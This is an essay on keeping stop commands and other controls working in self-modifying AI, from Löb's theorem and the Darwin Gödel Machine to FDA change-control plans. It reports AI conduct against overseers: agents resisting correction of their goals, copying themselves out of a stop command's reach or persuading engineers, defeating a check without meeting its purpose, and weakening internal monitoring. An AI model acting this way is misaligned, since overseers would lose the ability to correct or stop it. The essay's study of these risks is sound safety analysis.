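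In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend building systems this way from the start. Developers would prove that each of a finite set of operations is safe and then build systems only from those operations, which still allows an endless variety of systems. Melo and colleagues would also require every system to halt after a finite number of steps. In practice the rule would need to specify a maximum number, since a finite number of steps could take the server agent a thousand years.

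Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions of this kind can help with superintelligence. Engineers have verified restricted programs for tasks such as train scheduling, but a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty would need an unrestricted programming language and information about the whole world. This is a serious objection to proving that a system will never do harm, but a less serious one for control mechanisms. For example, seL4's integrity theorem holds whatever the enclosed program computes.

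Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, takes the stronger view that complete control is impossible and that developers should manage the risk instead. Haider's definition of complete control includes fully predicting what a system will do, but a stop command does not require that. An engineer can cut the power without knowing what the agent will do next. The advice to plan for a small rate of failure is still sensible, since even a proved mechanism runs on hardware that can break.

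### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

Another obstacle remains even if the gatekeeper is allowed to reject safe programs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which can approve more in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 poses a problem for the most straightforward design.

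Let S be a consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any statement A, Löb's theorem states:

If S proves "if S proves A, then A is true", then S proves A.

In other words, S can vouch for its own proofs of A only if it can already prove A.

The theorem follows from Gödel's discovery that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A is true". Adding the assumption that A is false gives a larger system that can prove that S does not prove A. This amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's result the larger system is inconsistent. Since adding the assumption that A is false to S leads to a contradiction, S proves A.

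Suppose the server agent deletes a file only after proving in S that the deletion is safe, and that it is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will delete a file only if S proves the deletion safe.
2. Before installing the successor, the agent has to prove that the successor's deletions will in fact be safe.
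3. It therefore needs to prove that if S proves a deletion safe, the deletion is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular deletion only if S already proves that deletion safe.

The agent would have to examine in advance every deletion the successor might ever make, which would leave little point in having a successor.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives an even stranger version. Suppose the agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems, using the same system S. If the assistant reports that it has proved a deletion safe, the agent cannot act on the report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the proof is correct.

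Löb's theorem also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms. The condition about control makes this difficulty worse, because the machine would have to prove that later versions, acting on their own proofs, will never disable the stop command. If meeting the condition depends on those later proofs being correct, the machine may be unable to approve any version that is free to rewrite itself again.

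### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

The simplest solution, which Weaver suggests, is for the original agent to keep the power to act and treat its successor as an assistant whose proofs it checks. For a system that modifies itself, this could mean barring changes to some parts of its code. Every action then has to wait for the old checker, but this may be worthwhile because the checker is one small program that never changes, so engineers can verify it thoroughly.

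The engineers could also let the agent act on a proof that a proof exists. This solves the problem of the assistant's report, but Weaver shows that it does not cover every case. The agent might prove "either the deletion is safe or S proves that it is safe" without being able to prove either half. Approving an independent successor is even harder, because the agent has to trust all the successor's future judgements at once.

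Alternatively, each successor could use a slightly weaker system. If an agent has an extra axiom stating that S is sound, meaning that whatever S proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses S alone. That successor lacks the axiom, so it cannot trust another agent that uses S. If the first agent starts with ten such axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, there can be only ten successors, a limit that an agent updating itself every night would reach in less than two weeks.

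Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the line of agents forever without any agent falling below a chosen strength. Weaver calls them clever but "nonstandard", and thinks the nonstandardness is probably unavoidable. His own solution replaces "the goal will be achieved" with "it is assertible that the goal will be achieved". A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The first agent may repeat "it is assertible that" κ₁ times, the next agent κ₂ times, and so on, with each number one less than the one before. No ordinary whole number can be reduced by one forever, so these numbers have no definite values. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number.

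His system also deliberately leaves out the rule that whatever is assertible is true, because including it would lead to contradictions. The server company would get a proof only that it is assertible, many times over, that the stop command works, which might reasonably not satisfy an engineer who wanted to know whether the command works.

Some researchers have changed the logic instead. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem. A developer who adopted one would need to find out which familiar reasoning steps it doesn't allow.

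Another option is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility will keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The weakness of this approach is that small doubts accumulate. Suppose the server agent installs a successor every night, each has a 99.9% chance of preserving the stop command, and a lost command never comes back. After 1,000 nights, the chance that the command still works is

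0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The obstacle matters less if people approve the successor, because Löb's theorem limits only what a system can prove about itself. Engineers can use stronger axioms than the agent does, or accept that S is sound because mathematicians have relied on it for a century. They can also choose a control mechanism that does not depend on the successor's reasoning. For example, they can prove, without relying on any theorem the successor proves, that it cannot write to the stop program's memory.

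### Which agents want to change their own goals

A system that can rewrite itself could also rewrite its goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked which agents would want to do this. They assumed that an agent can change itself in any way at any time, and found that whether it would want to change its goal depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

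Suppose the server agent can earn up to 1 point a day and expects to earn 0.8 by working. It discovers a command that would give it a new goal, under which it gets 1 point a day whatever happens. It would then stop working.

| Type of agent | How it scores a future day | Score if it changes its goal | Score if it keeps its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have by then | 1 | 0.8 |
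| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming its behaviour won't change | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how its behaviour will change | 0 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to award itself the maximum score forever. The program then only has to stop anyone from changing the goal back, so it might come to care only about its own survival and be hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no preference either way and may damage itself by accident.

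Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first version acts optimally, every later version will also act optimally by the original goal. If today's version is optimal, it will not install a version that would do worse in some situation that might arise tomorrow, because this would lower today's expected score. Tomorrow's version is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each day after that. The Gödel machine resembles this agent because it evaluates each rewrite by its present utility function and takes later behaviour into account.

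This theorem protects the agent's goal, which may not be what people want to protect. If the programmers made a mistake in the goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If learning would change its goal, the agent might also turn itself into a version that no longer learns. Everitt and colleagues add that the theorem does not rule out an agent tampering with the information it receives. The chess program would not change its goal of winning, but it might alter the program that reports who has won.

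### Four definitions of "incorruptible"

A rule requiring incorruptible controls would need a definition that somebody could check. Some systems that people have lost control of meet each of the four definitions below, and some that people still control do not.

| Definition | A case it wrongly passes | A case it wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism's code never changes. | The agent copies itself to a machine that the stop command does not reach. | Engineers repair a security flaw in the stop program. |
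| The system has no means of altering the mechanism. | The agent persuades an engineer to switch off the stop program. | The agent can update the stop program, but only after two engineers have checked and approved the change. |
| A stated property survives every permitted change. | The agent passes its work to an outside AI service that the property does not cover. | A new version is safe, but nobody can prove it. |
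| The system has no motive to alter the mechanism. | The agent breaks the stop command by accident during an update. | The agent wants to disable its off-switch but has no way to affect it. |

Unchanging code is the easiest to check, because engineers can compare the stop program with a stored copy every hour. But they can't use that comparison to check the network around the program or where the agent is running. The definition also gives developers a reason to leave known faults unfixed.

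A lack of means is a stronger requirement, and the seL4 proofs show that engineers can establish a version of it for a single computer. This is harder for a system that talks to people. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even minimal communication with a superintelligence cannot be completely safe. A developer could cut off all communication, but the system would then be useless.

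The advantage of defining incorruptibility by motive is that the agent would not look for gaps in its enclosure. However, an agent with no motive to break its stop command may also have no motive to protect it, as with utility indifference. The hostile agent in the last row is a debatable case. People control it for now, but many engineers would still prefer to fail it, because it could escape as soon as it found one weakness in the enclosure.

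### A property that survives every change

The remaining definition uses an inductive invariant. Engineers choose a property and show that it is true at the start and that every permitted change keeps it true. The property then stays true after any number of changes.

Suppose the server agent can run on several machines at once. Call the set of machines it is running on R. The stop program has a list of machines, L, and cuts off every machine on the list when an engineer gives the command. The property is that every machine in R is also in L, or R ⊆ L. At the start, the agent runs on one machine, which is on the list. The engineers permit three changes:

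- *Start on a new machine m.* The system adds m to L and only then to R. If every machine in R was on the list before, this is still true.
- *Leave machine m.* The system removes m from R and only then from L. The machines that remain in R are still on the list.
- *Rewrite the agent's code.* Neither R nor L changes.

The stop command therefore still reaches every copy after a million changes. The engineers do not have to understand the new code or trust its reasoning, so they avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. The system must add a machine to the list before starting a copy on it, because otherwise a stop command sent between the two steps would miss that copy.

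Suppose the engineers also permit the system to restore L from last night's backup, B. If the agent started on a new machine this morning, the restored list will not include it, and the property fails even though it was true before. The engineers must either forbid restoring the list or require a stronger property, that every machine in R is in both L and B. A new machine must then be added to both L and B before the agent starts on it, and removed from both after the agent leaves. With these rules, restoring the list keeps the property true.

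This is the most useful of the four definitions for a system that modifies itself, because it permits change and specifies what must stay the same. Its main weakness is that engineers can leave something out of the property. In this example, R contains only the company's machines, so the agent could pay an outside service to continue its work after every machine in R has stopped. The engineers could extend R to include outside services and let the agent hire them only through an account that the stop command closes.

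The proof also assumes that nobody can make an unpermitted change. Stopping the agent from making one requires a barrier such as a verified kernel, so the definition based on means is still needed. Stopping people is harder. If the agent persuades an engineer to start a copy on an unlisted machine, the agent has not altered anything itself, and the engineer may have had the authority to start it. The company could require two engineers to approve every new machine, but the agent might persuade them both.

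## The Darwin Gödel Machine: changing oneself by trial

A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, but for most useful changes nobody can find such a proof in practice. An extra search tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the model and the task, so the practical way to find out is to try it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own code and relies on test scores instead of proofs.

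### One cycle

The agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working routine. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent rewrites only the code around them. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every version has some chance.
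2. The parent examines the records of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does not run or can no longer edit code, the machine discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive, and promising children attempt more tasks.

A child that scores worse than its parent can stay in the archive, because a later version may build on it. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

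Over 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A similar run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that newer models have saturated SWE-bench. But the improvements carried over to another model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

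Suppose the server company improved its agent this way and wanted to test the stop command on every version. Supporting a claim that the command fails at most 1 time in 10,000 takes about three weeks of trials per version, so testing 80 versions would take more than four and a half years. If the company ran only 60 trials per version and saw no failures, it could support a limit of only 1 in 20. If it tested only the version it meant to deploy, the others would still have to run untested, because they write the code for later versions.

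### The precautions

Zhang and colleagues took four main precautions:

- every agent ran in an isolated environment with limited network access;
- each run had a strict time limit;
- the archive recorded the changes, so that people could trace a fault or return to an earlier version;
- the researchers monitored the agents' scores and the changes to their code.

The researchers also limited the agents to improving at coding tests and did not use any of them for real work. The agents could not edit the archive's rules or the method for choosing parents. The researchers did not present this restriction as a safeguard, and they left open the possibility of lifting it in future work. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor in which the procedure that generates improvements can also be modified.

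Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. However, *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) notes that the machine once defeated a check on its output without meeting the check's purpose. Isolation limits the damage such a version can do, but somebody has to read the record of changes to discover that version.

The paper warns that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-improvement could make a system's faults worse. The server agent's approval step, for instance, slows every deletion. If the company scored new versions only on how much work they finished, a version without that step would look like an improvement.

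### Four ways to become less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how safety changes when agents improve themselves at ordinary tasks. They looked separately at changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it those notes and asked it to write harmful programs. In the workflow experiment, an automatic method spent 20 rounds improving how another agent solved harmless coding problems. The resulting workflow generated three answers and chose the best one. Although this looked innocent, the answer it chose for a harmful request was often the most complete, and so the most harmful.

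| | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The fixes were two short instructions. One told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself. The other, added to the step where an answer was chosen, was to consider safety. Both helped, but neither fully restored the agent's original behavior.

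Changing the weights had a similar effect. Models that trained on coding tasks they had written became steadily less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

In a test of tool-making, agents built on eight models first made a tool for a harmless task and then received a similar task with a security risk. They handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The experiment took no measurements before the agents made their tools, so it shows that the tools were often unsafe but not that the agents had become less safe.

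The decline was sometimes sudden. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. A regulator who tested it at round 50 would have approved it, but by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

These results concern refusals, so they do not directly measure loss of control. But OpenAI counted better refusals among the safeguards that allowed it to release GPT-6 Astra, and an agent that keeps rewriting its own memory could lose such a safeguard after release.

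### Later experiments

Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion with newer methods and more models. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, models from three families refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first and about 70–75% after 500 steps of self-improvement, with most of the loss in the first 200 steps. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tested agents that stored experience only from harmless tasks. Attacks on them still soon succeeded more often, and none of the models recovered its original level of safety.

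Agents that changed themselves often became both more useful and more harmful. According to *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), self-improvement made agents more useful in 15 of 21 settings and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. One reason is that an agent may save an unsafe step as part of a successful procedure. *SEABench* (2026) also found that self-modified agents generally completed more tasks and had more safety failures. Its tests were designed to put agents under pressure, so the results show what can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

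Even memories and tools that are harmless in themselves can cause this. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent applies it outside the conditions in which it was valid. If the server agent learns that it may delete old log files on a test machine, it could destroy evidence of a break-in by doing the same on a customer's machine.

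### How overlapping safeguards disappear

A study by So and colleagues examined agents with several safeguards against the same harm. The first agent was an assistant whose notes sometimes contained another user's password. Four written rules told it, in different ways, to use only the right person's account, and two of the rules were each enough on their own. In most runs, the researchers proposed deleting one rule in each of eight rounds. Each deletion took effect automatically if the new version did better than the old one on a batch of 40 tasks.

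Deleting a rule causes almost no visible harm while another rule still works, so the danger did not show in the test scores. With the simplest test, five of six runs ended with password misuse above the researchers' limit of 5%. With a stricter test that also checked each version for harm in 120 trials, no run ended above the limit, but in five of the six, one more deletion could have pushed misuse above it.

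The lost rules mattered when the researchers changed the model. With the rules that remained in one run, the original model misused passwords in 2.5% of trials, but a weaker model did so in 57.5%. Two stronger models stayed at or below 5%. A company that moved its server agent to a cheaper model could therefore lose a protection that had passed every earlier test.

The other agent from So and colleagues cleared out old entries in a simulated operations service, as the server agent might. One of its four rules was to ask the owner before deleting anything. When the agent had few steps for each task, it solved 30% of harmless tasks if it had all four rules and 100% if it had none. A statistical test that rejected chance improvements could not reliably protect the rules, because dropping them really did raise the score.

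More testing could make the loss of protection more likely. When asking the owner lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, all six runs kept the protection with a 20-task test and lost it with a 40-task test. The larger test was better at detecting the gain from dropping the rule.

Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, their results do not show how often such losses happen in practice. But the results do show that testers who look only for harm may not notice that a safeguard is gone.

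### Safeguards that survived

The simplest remedy was to restore the safety rules after each round. In four runs, researchers did this while letting a model rewrite the assistant's instructions freely, and the assistant did no harm with the original model. Restoring the rules did not fully protect the assistant's behaviour, however, because one version still gained a new tip that discouraged extra account checks.

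In the operations service, protecting only the rule about asking the owner kept all six runs safe and lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points. Another method, which accepted a change only if the agent stayed safe with any one rule removed, also prevented the loss of protection. It did not lower the success rate in the password experiment, but it lowered it by 35 points in the operations service. The server company could test its own overlapping controls the same way, by disabling the approval step in an isolated copy and checking whether the list of forbidden machines still prevents harm.

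*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) puts all its safeguards in parts that the agent cannot modify, and recommends that developers do the same when deploying such a system. This advice is consistent with the seL4 proofs, which apply only to the limits on what a program may alter.

Safeguards that stay in place can still fail if their surroundings change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models optimise programs that check permissions. A faster program might reuse an earlier approval instead of checking again, which worked until the researchers introduced a new way to revoke permission. Of 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then acted without authority, although all had passed every earlier test. The slower original programs still worked correctly.

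The researchers next ran 48 series of changes, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine to manage the archive. In 22 of them, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old score, even though the archive contained a correct one. When the researchers retested the archive under the new conditions, the system chose a program that passed the original set of tests in all 48 series. In three of the 48, the chosen program failed when the researchers combined events in new ways.

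The system's response when every candidate failed also mattered. If it kept running the current program, a failure it had already detected continued. Returning to an earlier version that passed the current tests, or pausing if none did, ended the unsafe behaviour. In the main experiment, programs under such controls still cut operating costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing.

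Stricter acceptance rules can also block useful updates. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), they cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the system then missed 16.5% of real improvements. The tests used to select updates agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time, so the stricter rules made the system accept fewer updates without making it better at telling good ones from bad.

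In all these cases, people decided which rules to protect or what the tests should check. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) presents it as an open question whether a system can stay safe through repeated changes without any human input.

### Models that write their makers' code

A less literal form of self-modification is already routine, because AI models now write much of the code at the companies that train and monitor them. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

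Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's latest model as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Claude completed 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, but Claude also judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

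Outsiders cannot easily check these numbers, which come from a company that was preparing to go public, as Fortune (2026) notes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* questioned an earlier claim that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code. The newer figure is narrower because it counts only merged code, not scripts and experiments.

Claude does not decide by itself what its successor will be. People still choose the goals, and Anthropic says Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still has large gaps. People also have to review the code, and this has become a bottleneck. If engineers merge eight times as many lines but spend the same amount of time on review, each line gets an eighth as much attention as before.

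Anthropic therefore has Claude review proposed changes before they enter the codebase. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This is useful because human engineers had missed those bugs, but by the same estimate about two thirds of the bugs would still have got through. Claude may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the code.

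Some of this code may run the monitoring systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 two cases in which agents doing engineering work had weakened its monitoring. OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was still testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight.

### Losing a mechanism without an attack

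A company can lose a control mechanism even if no person or system tries to defeat it. In So and colleagues' experiments, the deletions went through because they raised the score or seemed to. A rule against sabotage would not cover this, and neither would a definition of "incorruptible" based on the system's motives. H.R. 9917 counts it as a loss of control if a system changes its safety restrictions without permission, but a developer that lets a system edit all its instructions has arguably given permission. A rule that covers such cases would have to be based on whether the mechanism still works, whatever caused the change.

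The requirement would also have to specify when a test result expires. A pass applies to one version of a system, running on a particular model with particular permissions. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* suggests recording the conditions behind each result and testing again when a relevant one changes. A company whose server agent updates itself every night might have to repeat the tests every night, but it could shorten them by keeping the stop command where no version of the agent can alter it.

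## Medical devices that change after approval

If a test result covers only one version of a system, somebody has to decide which later changes need a new test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, has been working on this problem since 2019, when it published a discussion paper on software that learns. It now approves some changes in advance, together with the tests they must pass.

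### Why learning software fits the old rules badly

A company generally has to apply to the FDA again before it significantly changes a device, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. This works well enough for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years. But every time hospitals buy new scanners, a company might want to retrain its program for reading medical images. If each retraining needs its own application, patients wait longer for a better version. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns of "significant regulatory bottlenecks" for this reason.

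Letting the software change freely would cause the opposite problem. According to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Doctors would then be relying on an approval given to an earlier version. This could affect many products, since the number of AI devices with FDA authorisation grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

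### The predetermined change control plan

On 29 December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a legal basis for approving device changes in advance by adding section 515C (titled *Predetermined change control plans for devices* in the U.S. Code) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company may submit a plan of future changes with its application. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make any change consistent with it without applying again.

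Many devices reach the market through clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, the "predicate". The U.S. Code requires a cleared device to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate and to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A company therefore cannot sell a faulty device on the promise of repairing it in the next update. Under the strict requirement for AI, a developer likewise cannot deploy a system with inadequate control mechanisms on the promise of fixing them later.

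Another clause in the U.S. Code prevents small changes from adding up across products. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one, it must use the version of the older device that the FDA originally reviewed, not one that the maker has since changed under a plan.

The guidance now in force is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. It is not binding, so a company may satisfy the law in another way. It recommends a plan with three parts:

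- a description of modifications, which lists the changes the company intends to make;
- a modification protocol, which explains how the company will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update, and what results count as a pass;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

### A program that looks for bleeding in the brain

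Suppose a company sells a program that examines CT scans of adults' heads and flags possible bleeding, so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The FDA has approved it for two makes of scanner. The company expected hospitals to buy other makes, so its application included the following plan.

| Change | Covered by the plan? | Test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the program on scans from a new make of CT scanner | Yes | It meets the original standards on the new scanner and does no worse on the old ones or for any group of patients. | The company keeps the current version and does not support the new scanner. |
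| Retrain it on more scans from the approved scanners | Yes | It meets the same standards on scans it has never seen. | The company keeps the current version. |
| Flag more scans, at the cost of more false alarms | Yes, within stated limits | It still meets the standard for false alarms. | The company restores the old setting. |
| Read children's scans | No | The company needs a new application. | |
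| Send patients home without a radiologist's opinion | No | The company needs a new application. | |

The last two changes fall outside the plan, even though the code might stay exactly the same, because they alter whom the program is for or what people rely on it to do.

The standard for missed bleeding could work as follows. The program's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. The company must show, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity is above 88%. It tests a retrained version on 400 scans that show bleeding, and the program flags 368 of them, or 92%. The confidence interval is approximately

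0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 0.92 ± 0.027.

The lower end is 89.3%, so the new version passes. If the company had tested only 100 scans and the program had flagged 92, the lower end would have been 86.7% and the version would have failed. The company must therefore collect enough scans from the new scanner before it can release the update.

A fixed standard is important here. If the plan required only that each version's sensitivity be no more than 2 percentage points below the previous version's, five updates could lower sensitivity from 92% to 82% even though each passed its test.

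The plan should also limit how often the company may try again. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 88% should fail, but it has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the company reuses the same scans instead, it may gradually adapt the program to those particular patients.

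### What companies have done with the plans

Fibresolve is an AI system that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the FDA authorised the plan for changing it together with the original product. The system is "locked", meaning it does not learn while doctors are using it. When its developers retrained it, the new version had to meet the same standards for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) as the original. They never put the same patient's data in both the training set and the test set. Before releasing the new version, they also had to show that it was not inferior to the old one for particular groups of patients.

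*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where new scanners and images give companies a reason to retrain their models.

This count of permissions does not measure how many updates companies have released under their plans, how many they abandoned after a failed test, or whether patients were better off. Fibresolve shows that a company can use a plan to update a diagnostic program, but one case is not enough to establish that the method catches bad updates. Outsiders would also struggle to check the comparisons between groups of patients, because only 77 of the 168 public summaries reported the patients' sex, race or ethnicity at all.

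### The European exception for planned changes

The EU AI Act contains a similar idea. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in its technical file do not count as substantial.

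*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the Act does not specify how much detail this description needs. The omission could matter a great deal, because a provider who writes "the system will improve with experience" has exempted almost everything. Others can check a specific limit, such as "we will retrain the program on scans from these three scanners." The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed in 2023 that planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable, and European regulators could adopt the same test.

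The exception is reasonable for learning systems, but its strictness also depends on who approves the range. In the United States, the FDA decides whether to accept a plan. In the EU, outside organisations called notified bodies check many medical devices, but for most other high-risk uses the provider assesses itself. The maker of a program that screens job applicants could define the range, test a change and decide that it falls inside the range without any outside approval.

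### Autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers autonomous weapons, whose mistakes can kill people immediately. Once activated, they can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before use. The exceptions include some defensive systems that an operator supervises.

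A later version of a weapon needs a new senior review at both stages if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. After a weapon's initial operational testing, engineers must test any further change, even one that doesn't need a new review, to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. They must also look for new "operating states", which may need additional tests.

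The testing rules do not mention machine learning, but "any further changes" is broad enough to cover what a weapon learns. A weapon that learned during a mission would change before anyone could test it. The simplest way to comply is therefore to lock the weapon's software in the field and install new versions only after testing, as Fibresolve's developers did.

Before the weapon enters service, officials must also verify that engineers have shown they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that operators have clear procedures for deactivating its functions. This is very close to the strict requirement, because the means of correction have to work before deployment. However, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent that attacks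 only through computer networks.

The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms that match the possible consequences of an unintended attack or interference by "unauthorized parties". Like Article 15 of the EU AI Act, this wording fits an enemy breaking into the weapon better than it fits a weapon whose own software alters its limits.

Monitoring rules also depend on people following them. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI had filled three of its ten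 posts. The survey concerned those principles, which are separate from the directive, and some projects were at an early stage. But the directive relies on similar monitoring to discover when a weapon or its surroundings have changed enough to need new tests.

The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the department's website still has the January 2023 text. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum aims to speed up the adoption of AI and ensure that systems in use are "robust, steerable, controllable".

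### What the method assumes

These rules all treat a system as intact while it stays within a pre-approved range. This definition suits software that has to change and, like the inductive invariant, specifies what must remain true. But it relies on conditions that a CT program meets much more easily than a general-purpose AI agent does.

One difference is that people choose the changes to a medical device. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance covered changes that software makes automatically as well as those people make by hand, according to McDermott Will & Emery, but people wrote the list of changes in both cases. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, invents its own next feature. Its developers could restrict it to a list, but they would lose many of the improvements they had not thought of, which are the main reason to let a system improve itself.

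The company must also be able to describe the range of changes usefully. "A new make of CT scanner" is a narrow category, and the company knows that the main danger is missed bleeding, but "a new tool for the server agent" could mean a faster search or a way of creating administrator accounts. Even a narrow description may fail to reveal the danger. Models that Shao and colleagues trained on harmless coding tasks became less safe, although most reviewers would have seen nothing wrong with a plan to retrain on more code.

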